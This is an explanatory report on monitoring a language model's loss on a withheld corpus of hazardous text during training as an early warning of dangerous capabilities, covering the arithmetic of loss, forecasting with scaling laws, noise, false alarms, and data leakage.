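# Tracking loss on held-out hazardous text during training as an early warning of dangerous capabilities

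## The proposal and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. Developers build one by training a neural network on trillions of words, repeatedly adjusting it so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. The model learns a good deal about the world from this training, including subjects where knowledge can do great harm, such as engineering pathogens or breaking into computers. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous capabilities. They do the most thorough testing late, using question sets and practical exercises suited to a finished or nearly finished model.

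One proposal would add an earlier warning of dangerous capabilities. A developer or an outside body would collect text from a sensitive field and keep it out of the training data. At regular points during training, the developer would measure how well the model predicts that text. If the predictions improved faster than the model's general progress could explain, the developer would run its tests for dangerous capabilities sooner, and perhaps tighten security around the model in the meantime. No published study appears to have tried the whole scheme on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), so the case for it relies on related work.

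### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model only predicts text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, in large part through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and developers can load any of them to see what the model could do at that point. Held-out text is text that developers keep out of the training data so that the model cannot score well on it by memorising it.

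Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To score a model on a held-out text, take the probability that it gave to each token on the basis of the tokens before it, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The average is the cross-entropy loss, here simply the loss. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens).

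Loss is measured in nats per token, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that, after "I", a model gives the next three words the invented probabilities 0.05, 0.20 and 0.01. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61 nats, and their average, the loss, is 3.07. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 21.5, which means that the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and some writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

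Both numbers depend on how a model splits text into tokens. A second model might split "chocolate" into two tokens, giving the first half a probability of 0.0125 and the second half 0.8. The whole word still has a probability of 0.01, so this model predicts the sentence exactly as well as the first. But its total loss is averaged over four tokens instead of three, which lowers its loss per token to 2.30 nats and its perplexity to 10. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their per-token perplexity look lower than it would in a fair comparison.

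Bits per byte removes the distortion. It is the total loss over the text, converted from nats to bits (one bit is 0.693 nats) and divided by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model. The three words after "I", with their spaces, take 22 bytes, so both imaginary models have a loss of 0.60 bits per byte. Within a single training run, the way text is split into tokens normally stays fixed, so nats per token is enough.

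The reference corpus is the curated text from a sensitive field that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for measurement. Domain loss is the model's loss on that corpus, and general loss is its loss on a broad held-out sample of ordinary text. Domain loss will fall during almost any training run because the model is getting better at English and at science, so a fall alone is no cause for alarm. A monitor would therefore also track relative loss, which is domain loss divided by either general loss or the loss on a harmless neighbouring field. If domain loss and general loss both drop by a tenth, the ratio stays the same because the model has improved no more on the sensitive text than on ordinary text.

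### Why general loss hides a narrow field

Developers already track general loss closely, so one might hope that it would do the job. It can't, and the reason is arithmetic. General loss is an average over tokens. If a fraction f of the tokens come from a hazardous field, then

general loss = (1 − f) × loss on everything else + f × loss on the hazardous text.

Suppose hazardous text makes up 1 token in 10,000, and the model's loss on it falls by 0.2 nats. This is a sizeable improvement, since the model now gives the correct tokens about 22 percent more probability on a geometric average. But it lowers the general loss by only 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 nats. Even if the loss on hazardous text fell from 3 nats to zero, meaning perfect prediction, the general loss would fall by only 0.0003 nats.

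Real figures give a sense of how small this is. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the slower pace, ordinary progress covers 0.00002 nats in some eight hours. At the faster pace it takes a little over one. (The trend runs across successive models and not within one training run, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

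Abilities show the same pattern. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth, predictable decline of general loss with abrupt gains on some tasks. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion got it right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion did so 80 percent of the time. General loss showed no corresponding jump. Any one task is a tiny share of what a model might have to predict, so performance on it can change fast while the average changes smoothly.

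This is a good reason to measure narrow text separately. But the reference corpus can have the same problem, because a field such as virology is itself broad. Suppose the passages that matter, such as practical details that textbooks leave out, make up 1 percent of the corpus. A fall of 0.2 nats on those passages then lowers the domain loss by only 0.002 nats, and whether a developer could tell that from noise depends on the size and make-up of the corpus. A corpus of mostly introductions and literature reviews would hide changes on the passages that matter, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

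### The tests that the signal would precede

An early warning is useful only if it arrives before the results of slower tests. Here, those are the tests described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. Most of the work is automatic and takes days.

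In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence in laboratory work, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. For models near a threshold of concern, the Forum estimates that testing takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the first findings need closer study.

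Threat simulation assessments most closely resemble a real attack. Novices might work through a safe stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, while testers measure how much the help raises their success rate. The Forum gives no typical duration for these studies, but it describes them as extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers may do better to run them periodically than for every model.

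Few of these tests suit a half-trained model. According to the Forum, a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and assessing models during training still raises technical problems that need research. Yet some dangers can arise before release. If a capable adversary stole a model's weights (its parameters) in the middle of training, tests planned for the following month would come too late. Loss can be measured much earlier, on any passage, even when the model has read only a twentieth of its training text. The Forum also warns that refusals, among other things, can make a capable model look weak on a benchmark. Measuring loss avoids this problem because it does not involve asking the model a question that it could refuse to answer.

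There are also cheaper tests than these. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models trail the leaders. The developer picks inexpensive benchmarks for each danger and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" on them, well below the scores of human experts and of leading models. For biology, the template suggests a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 57.4. A model that stays under every threshold needs no more than this light testing, provided that its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Once a model reaches a threshold, a heavier regime applies at once. The developer then repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one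 evaluated. (Effective compute is the computation that a standard training recipe would need to reach the same loss.)

METR's template also has developers use the trend across their own models to forecast how much more computation would push a model past a threshold. The template does not mention loss on hazardous text, but this loss could serve as a preliminary check that takes even fewer resources than the benchmarks, or as another input to the forecasts.

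### Four things that have to be true

The proposal depends on four claims: domain loss takes little compute to measure, changes continuously, moves before benchmark scores do, and tracks the capability that matters. The claims get harder to defend in roughly that order, and the warning would fail if any of them were false.

Measuring loss takes little computation or labor. A developer runs the text through the model and records the probabilities it assigns, without having to write questions, grade answers or recruit novices. This takes about a third as much computation per token as training, which must also work out how to adjust the network. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, one pass over a reference corpus of 10 million tokens would add about a three-millionth to the total computation, and a thousand passes would add about 0.03 percent. Gathering the corpus takes more work because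 it requires experts, and the resulting collection of hazardous text must itself be guarded.

Loss is by definition a continuous function of the probability the model gives the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a benchmark question a probability of 0.05 and some wrong answer 0.40. With more training, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.30 while that of the wrong one stays at 0.40. A test that marks only the model's top choice records a failure both times, but the loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 nats to 1.2.

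That example also shows why one might expect loss to move first. In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) wrote, "Loss improves early, while downstream capabilities lag." He wanted developers to stop a run well short of full scale, check both loss and real capabilities, and test more and more often as the model neared the previous frontier. His short post reports no experiment, but he urged researchers to find out whether loss can predict the results of capability tests. The lead time is how long before a benchmark shows a capability the loss would have given warning. The invented probabilities above prove that a lead time can exist, but not whether it would be hours or weeks.

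The last link, from loss to capability, is the weakest. Even on a multiple-choice test, the model with the lower loss may be less accurate. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first puts a probability of 0.6 on the right answer nine times and 0.4 once, so it gets nine right, with a loss of 0.55 nats. The second puts 0.95 on the right answer eight times and 0.45 twice, so it gets eight right, with a loss of 0.20. The second model has the lower loss because it is much more confident in its correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes this formally and concludes that perplexity will select a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen by enough to match. The result shows that lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, not that the two usually diverge in practice.

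Predicting text is also different from being able to do something with it. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Domain loss during pretraining is evidence about the knowledge. A model could become very good at predicting virology papers and still be a poor guide for a novice in the lab, and later training could make it a much better guide without any change in the pretraining loss.

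### Published support

The same Frontier Model Forum account comes closest to an industry endorsement of the proposal. It lists perplexity among the measurements suited to relative capability assessments, and notes that developers can measure it during training on "scientific, technical, or domain-specific datasets". Such measurements can give results before ordinary benchmarks apply, and they track a model's development more continuously. The Forum also names perplexity as a possible leading indicator, meaning a light test run throughout training to identify models that warrant heavier testing. It reports that some developers have begun to build dashboards that show such indicators in real time, though this was not yet established practice in April 2025.

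The Forum then describes how a developer might respond to a warning. A large jump in a risk-relevant area may call for immediate investigation. If further tests confirm the danger, the developer may strengthen security for the rest of the training run, restrict access, or add safeguards before its own staff start using the model. This is very close to the proposal, except that the Forum discusses perplexity on technical text in general and does not describe a corpus of hazardous material that developers deliberately keep out of training. The Forum also offers no data on how well perplexity has worked as an indicator.

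The Forum also grants that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean in the real world, that the science of predicting capabilities is "nascent", and that extrapolating a model's final capabilities from early snapshots is hard. It defends the more modest claim that a sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models can be informative even when no one can say exactly what it means. That is enough for an alarm, but far from enough to forecast how dangerous the finished model will be.

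In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt loss as a common measure for comparing models and informing shared safety standards. The post came with OpenAI's own figures, which Cotra and colleagues analysed. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

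Pachocki's measure is a general one, the loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he predicts further transformative capabilities once the loss enters a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 nats, a perplexity of about 2. He adds that he does not know what those capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. A general loss can therefore suggest that new capabilities are coming without identifying them. A drop in loss specific to text about toxicology, for example, would at least help a developer choose which tests to run first.

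*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki lists with his own idea. Losses are hard to compare between developers. They are far removed from any evaluation a developer could act on. They miss progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows the floor, the loss below which no predictor could go because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Measuring loss on text from a specific field helps with the second difficulty but does little for the others, although comparison between developers matters less when each one watches only its own training runs.

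Anthropic replied in December through its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss need not be as reliable for an early warning as for a limit, because a false alarm means some days of extra testing for the developer, whereas a limit set in the wrong place halts a training run or lets a dangerous one continue. Still, the forecasts Kaplan has in mind concern a model's overall strength, and they would not by themselves show that a forecast about one narrow field is reliable.

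Neither the Forum, METR nor Pachocki makes loss on hazardous text a trigger for action. METR's triggers are benchmark scores. In a case from August 2026, the trigger was a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework classes as "Critical". The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which makes the run itself the trigger. None of these public proposals contains a trigger based on domain loss, but there may be one in a developer's 2026 safety framework or in one of the system cards that companies publish about the testing of their models.

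## How a monitor would work and how small a change it could detect

Because domain loss normally falls throughout training, a monitor has to forecast it as well as measure it. Measuring it is precise and takes little compute. Forecasting it is much less precise and takes much more compute, and the forecast's errors largely determine how small a change the monitor could detect. Many of the calculations below use assumed numbers, marked as illustrative, because there appear to be no published measurements for a frontier model on hazardous text.

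### The procedure

The developer starts with a reference corpus and a matched corpus, which contains the same kinds of document from a harmless field. If the reference corpus contains laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, the matched corpus might contain protocols for baker's yeast. The documents should also match in length, date and style, so that a model that gets better at predicting protocols in general improves on both. The developer then freezes both collections, since swapping documents would itself change the loss.

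At each checkpoint, the developer runs both collections through the model and records the loss on every document in bits per byte, so the figures can be compared with those of earlier models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) used a similar routine for ordinary text, measuring loss on the same 493 million held-out tokens after every 5 percent of training. The loss curves were regular enough that a departure from the expected shape could help diagnose a problem with the run.

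Next comes the forecast. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law. For the monitor, this would be

domain loss ≈ K × (general loss − g)^κ + d,

where g and d are the floors below which the two losses cannot go, and K and κ describe how one follows the other. The developer estimates the four constants from earlier runs, then puts in the current general loss to get the expected domain loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that this form fits well across model designs, tokenizers and training settings, though on some datasets it fits less well for models with high loss. Forecasts for the earliest checkpoints may therefore be poor.

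Finally, the developer raises an alarm if the measured loss is too far below the forecast. With illustrative numbers, if the forecast is 2.00 nats and the limit is a gap of 0.04, a measured loss of 1.95 sets off the alarm. The developer then checks the matched corpus to help find the cause. If its loss has also dropped below its forecast, the model has probably improved at scientific text in general. If only the reference corpus shows a gap, the developer has a stronger reason to start testing for dangerous capabilities.

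The developer should fix the forecast and the limit before the run starts, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the result. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a precedent for ordinary loss, in which Marin, an open model-building project, published a forecast of 2.252 before launching a run of 10^23 operations. The finished model's loss was below the forecast, which was good news for Marin, but on hazardous text the monitor is designed to detect such a result as a warning.

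### Cost and measurement error

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Scoring 1 million tokens with a model of 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 operations, or 2 billionths of a training run of 10^26 operations. Scoring the matched corpus as well doubles this, and scoring both at 1,000 checkpoints would take 4 millionths of the run. Eight chips, each performing an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would score one corpus in about a minute.

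The precision of the result depends more on the number of documents than on the number of tokens. A model that has just learned about a technique will predict every sentence about it better, so the tokens in one document improve together and are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this can matter. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

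The developer should also score the same documents every time. Some documents are much harder to predict than others, but they stay harder from one checkpoint to the next, so subtracting a document's old loss from its new one removes most of that variation. If s is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of documents, the standard error of the average change is

SE = s / √n.

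Suppose the developer scores the same 1,000 documents at two checkpoints, and the change in loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The standard error of the average change is then 0.1 / √1,000, or about 0.003 nats. If the developer instead drew 1,000 fresh documents at each checkpoint, and the losses of individual documents had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error would be 0.022 nats, about seven times as large. Both standard deviations are illustrative.

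A model that writes out answers may answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise to an ordinary benchmark. Loss also has the advantage of avoiding this noise, because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities. In one of Miller's worked examples, the noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

A smooth curve can still be misleading. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve drawn from the same questions at every step does not show how much it would change with another, equally good set of questions. The same is true of documents, so a developer should calculate the error from the spread across documents, not from the smoothness of the curve.

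An error of 0.003 nats is larger than the 0.002-nat fall in domain loss in the earlier example, where the model improved by 0.2 nats on the 1 percent of passages that mattered. Detecting a 0.002-nat fall four times out of five would take about 20,000 documents, even with a perfect forecast. Scoring the practical passages separately would work better. With 100 of them and an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard error is 0.03 nats, so a fall of 0.2 nats would be easy to detect.

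There is some evidence that a smaller, better-chosen set can work better. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared how far benchmarks separate models (signal) with how much scores fluctuate during training (noise). Sixteen subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test. However, they chose those subjects for their ratios, so a developer who did the same would need to check the choice on new training runs.

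### Errors in the forecast

The standard error covers uncertainty in the measured loss but not error in the forecast it is compared with. A developer could therefore score a billion tokens and still raise a false alarm because the forecast was wrong.

The usual way to forecast loss is with a power law. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who found that gaps between kinds of text can narrow, persist or widen as models grow, write it as

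E(F) = αF^(−β),

where E is the loss, F is the scale of training (here, computation), α sets the starting level and β is the rate of improvement. Dividing the law for domain loss by the law for general loss gives the relative loss:

G(F) = γF^(Δβ).

Here γ is the ratio of the two α's, and Δβ is the β for general text minus the β for the domain. If the domain improves faster, Δβ is negative and the relative loss falls steadily. With illustrative exponents of 0.05 for general text and 0.06 for the domain, every tenfold increase in computation lowers the relative loss by 2.3 percent, even without a jump. A monitor that flagged every fall in relative loss would therefore raise false alarms during ordinary training.

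Held and colleagues caution that these laws assume a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, a wide enough range of scales and little variation from factors other than scale. Real runs often violate these assumptions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) developed a more elaborate law because loss curves bend away from a single power law. Its average error on held-out results from the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, was still 5.89 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted a standard law to the losses of models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, and its predictions for those same models were typically off by about 4 percent.

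Forecasts can be more accurate when the target model is not much larger than the models used to make the forecast. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from models up to a little over half its size. The typical error was 0.0174 nats with the most widely used formula and 0.0056 nats with one that includes an interaction between model size and data. The losses were around 2 nats, so the second formula's typical error was about 0.3 percent.

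Loss is harder to forecast for frontier runs because they are often much larger than earlier runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that when the exponent is uncertain, the forecast error grows with the logarithm of the distance from the earlier runs, and that having to estimate the floor increases the error further. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to separate batches of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, where the forecast depends increasingly on the floor, and the estimates of the floor varied widely.

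Domain loss is better forecast from general loss than from computation because much of what makes a run better or worse than expected should affect both losses, so the shared error partly cancels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that predicting one loss from another was in some settings more accurate than extrapolating a scaling law fitted to a single dataset. They did not test this on anything as narrow as a corpus about pathogens, where less of the error may cancel.

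### What a surprise is worth in compute

A drop of a few hundredths of a nat means little on its own, but the power law converts it into effective compute. If the measured loss is a fraction r of the forecast, an ordinary run would have needed r^(−1/β) times as much computation to reach it. With an illustrative β of 0.05, an unexpected drop of 2 percent gives

0.98^(−1/0.05) = 0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5.

The model predicts the sensitive text as well as one trained normally with 1.5 times the compute. METR's template calls for a new full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which by the same conversion would correspond to a 6.7 percent drop in loss.

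The compute needed for a given drop in loss depends on whether the loss has a floor, a value it cannot go below. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated that the best loss achievable with C operations is 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084). On that curve, a 2 percent drop takes about 1.6 times the compute at 10^21 operations. At 10^26, far beyond any run they trained, it would take about 2.4 times, because the loss is closer to the floor. A developer who ignored the floor could therefore underestimate the significance of a small unexpected drop in a very large model's loss.

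### Noise between checkpoints and runs

Loss also varies for reasons unrelated to scale. Developers start training from random parameter values and shuffle the training text. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared small runs that differed only in one of these random choices, and their training losses typically differed by a little over 0.01 nats. That is more than three times the illustrative measurement error, and scoring more documents would not reduce it.

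A frontier developer cannot train ten copies of a model to measure this variation. Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between those models also fluctuated more over the last checkpoints of a single run. This fluctuation accounted for 82 percent of the differences between benchmarks in the noise from starting values, and 86 percent in the noise from data order. A developer can therefore learn from one run which texts give noisy results. To convert the fluctuation into the size of the variation between runs, the developer would still need a few repeated runs at a smaller scale.

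The same study supports using loss rather than accuracy. When the researchers replaced each benchmark's normal score with the bits per byte the model needed for the correct answer, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Predictions of a larger model's results improved on 73 percent of the benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error grew from 7.6 to 27.8 percent. These losses were measured on short correct answers, whereas a reference corpus consists of whole documents.

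Results from a single checkpoint can be badly misleading. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one training method appeared to raise a model's score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but the average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, evaluated the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and removed some of the noisiest benchmarks from its evaluation suite.

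Averaging over several checkpoints makes a small change easier to detect. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks, and the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint but 3.5 when he averaged over five. Averaging also delays the warning. If a developer scores the corpus after every 5 percent of training, five checkpoints span a fifth of the run. Scoring takes so little compute that the developer could do it far more often, but measurements taken close together share much of their noise, so averaging them helps less.

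The smallest jump the monitor could detect depends on the combined error. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 2 nats, the measurement error is 0.003 nats, the variation between runs is 0.01 nats and the forecast error is 0.02 nats, or 1 percent of the loss. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the combined error is about 0.023 nats. Measurement contributes only 2 percent of the variance, so quadrupling the number of documents would hardly reduce the combined error.

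If the errors follow a bell curve and the developer accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary runs, the alarm should go off at a gap of about 0.037 nats. A real jump would have to be about 0.056 nats, or 2.8 percent, for the monitor to detect it four times out of five. Under the simple power law, a jump of that size would take about 1.8 times the compute. With a perfect forecast and no variation between runs, a jump of 0.008 nats would be enough.

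### False alarms when jumps are rare

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of real capability jumps it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary runs in which it goes off anyway. Its calibration is how closely the capability predicted from the loss matches the capability that testers later measure. None of these determines the lead time, which is how far ahead of the benchmark the monitor gives its warning. A monitor might catch every jump but only an hour before the benchmark does, or warn a month ahead without showing whether the model can now help a novice a little or a lot.

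Even a fairly good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if real jumps are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent covers 200 training runs, 4 of which contain a real jump. It would catch about 3 of the real jumps (0.80 × 4) and raise false alarms in about 10 of the other runs (0.05 × 196), so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

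That may be acceptable for a warning that leads only to extra testing, because the developers would investigate 13 runs instead of 200, but not for a limit that halts runs automatically.

The developer could require a larger gap before raising an alarm. With the same errors as before, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would leave about 2 false alarms in the 200 runs, but the chance of detecting a jump of 0.056 nats would fall from 80 to about 56 percent. A missed jump could do far more harm than a week of unnecessary tests.

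The false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole training run. If a developer checked the loss 20 times with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. In practice, errors at neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

The developer needs a record of past forecasts to set the alarm limit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against the common practice of setting the margin by refitting the curve to resampled data and measuring the spread of the results, because that spread reflects uncertainty in the curve but not how far a new run may land from it. The paper recommends conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the errors of earlier forecasts. The developer fits the curve to smaller runs, forecasts larger ones that have already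 finished, and sorts the errors by size. The alarm limit is then a gap that only a chosen share of past runs exceeded.

If a developer has n comparable past runs, an ordinary new run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of showing the largest gap of all. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 past runs. Few developers will have that many at the frontier, and smaller runs are a doubtful substitute because the method assumes that the new run resembles the past ones.

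Sensitivity is even harder to establish, since real jumps are rare. If a monitor caught 3 out of 4, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. Developers would have to create jumps deliberately to measure it more precisely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in how models tend to behave, adapts a method that includes two useful checks. The first compares two samples from the same model to see whether the detector reports a difference that isn't there. The second tests whether it detects a known effect. To run the second check on a loss monitor, a developer could secretly add medical text to some small training runs and see whether the staff running the monitor could pick them out. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are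 40 to 60 percent too small, which is a good reason to run the first check as well.

### Ordinary causes of a sudden fall

The training schedule can itself cause a drop in loss that looks like a jump in capability. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, towards the end of training. The loss then falls quickly as the parameters settle. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that this improved the loss by a constant 2.45 percent, about the size of the unexpected drop that the monitor is meant to detect, although the models it studied do not write text one token after another, as most language models do.

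A developer could not simply subtract a constant for the improvement, because Ajroldi and colleagues found that it varies in ordinary language models. It was larger for bigger models, for higher learning rates and, generally, for smaller batches (the text the model processes before each update), and it tended to grow later in training. The developer would have to compare each checkpoint with earlier runs at the same stage of the schedule, or use a formula like the one in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), which predicts the whole loss curve for a given schedule. General loss also falls during the decay, so a forecast based on general loss should remove part of the effect. How much it removes depends on whether the decay helps with virology as much as with ordinary text, which none of these studies measured.

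Developers also tend to change the training data while the learning rate is falling. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, tested larger shares of chosen data, including Arabic and mathematical text, during this phase, in the last 10 percent of training, and benchmark results improved. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) drew about 10 percent of the examples in this phase from a target field such as medicine. If a developer did this with biology, both the falling learning rate and the added biology text would probably lower the loss on a biological reference corpus.

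Changing the training data also makes the forecast less reliable. *LLMs on the Line* finds that the relation between one loss and another depends mainly on the training data, so constants estimated from runs with the old mixture may not fit the new one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives laws that predict the loss on a target domain from the model's size, the number of training tokens and the share of each data source, even when the target is not among the sources. A developer could use such a law to make a new forecast before changing the mixture.

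But if the developer adds a great deal of biology text and the domain loss falls exactly as predicted, the monitor will raise no alarm, even though the model has learned more biology. A developer should therefore treat a large planned increase in sensitive or neighbouring text as a reason to test the model, whatever the monitor shows.

Leakage, by contrast, can lower the loss without the model learning anything general. Suppose copies of 30 of the 1,000 reference documents end up in the training data, and the model memorises them, so that its loss on each drops from 2.0 to 0.5 nats (illustrative figures). The domain loss falls by 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045 nats, which exceeds the 0.037 limit calculated above, although the model has improved on only 3 percent of the corpus.

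The losses on individual documents would reveal a leak like this. Loss would fall enormously on thirty documents and hardly at all on the other 970, whereas a real gain in knowledge should lower it on many documents. The median change, unlike the average, would be close to zero. Developers could also search the training data for passages from the corpus.

Paraphrased copies of a reference document are harder to find because a search for exact matches would miss them. Developers increasingly train on text that another model has rewritten, and Qin and colleagues generated up to 16 paraphrases of each document in their experiments, in formats such as tables and lists of frequently asked questions. If a reference document entered the training data in this form, the loss on the original might fall modestly, much as it would if the model had learned the subject.

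Leakage can also conceal a real jump. If earlier models had memorised those 30 documents, the forecast for the next model would be 0.045 nats too low. If the developer then removed the copies from the training data, the next model's loss would be above the forecast, and a real improvement of 0.045 nats would only bring it back to the forecast. Whoever holds the corpus would therefore need to check the earlier training runs for copies as carefully as the new one.

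## Studies that predict benchmark scores from loss

A developer who sees domain loss fall unexpectedly will want to know what the model can now do. No published study appears to answer that for hazardous skills in a frontier training run, but researchers have studied it at length with ordinary text and benchmarks. Most of this work is observational. Researchers measure the loss and benchmark score of each model or checkpoint in a set, then fit a curve through the points.

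Du and colleagues (2024) claimed that performance on a task becomes predictable once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, but not before. If so, a developer could test more often as a model neared the threshold for a dangerous skill, but nobody can locate a threshold before some model has crossed it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests are much harder to predict than loss because accuracy depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which the loss on the right answer does not reveal.

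### How wrong answers affect the score

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. The loss on the right answer is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, however the model divides the remaining 0.6 among the wrong options. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model's top choice is correct. If one wrong option gets 0.5 and the others get 0.05 each, its top choice is incorrect. The loss guarantees a correct top choice only when the right answer has a probability above 0.5, because no other option can then be higher.

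Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric matters in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the model's score and the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they scored models by the log-probability of the right answer. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent when they used the right answer's probability relative to the other options, and it was lower still with accuracy. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

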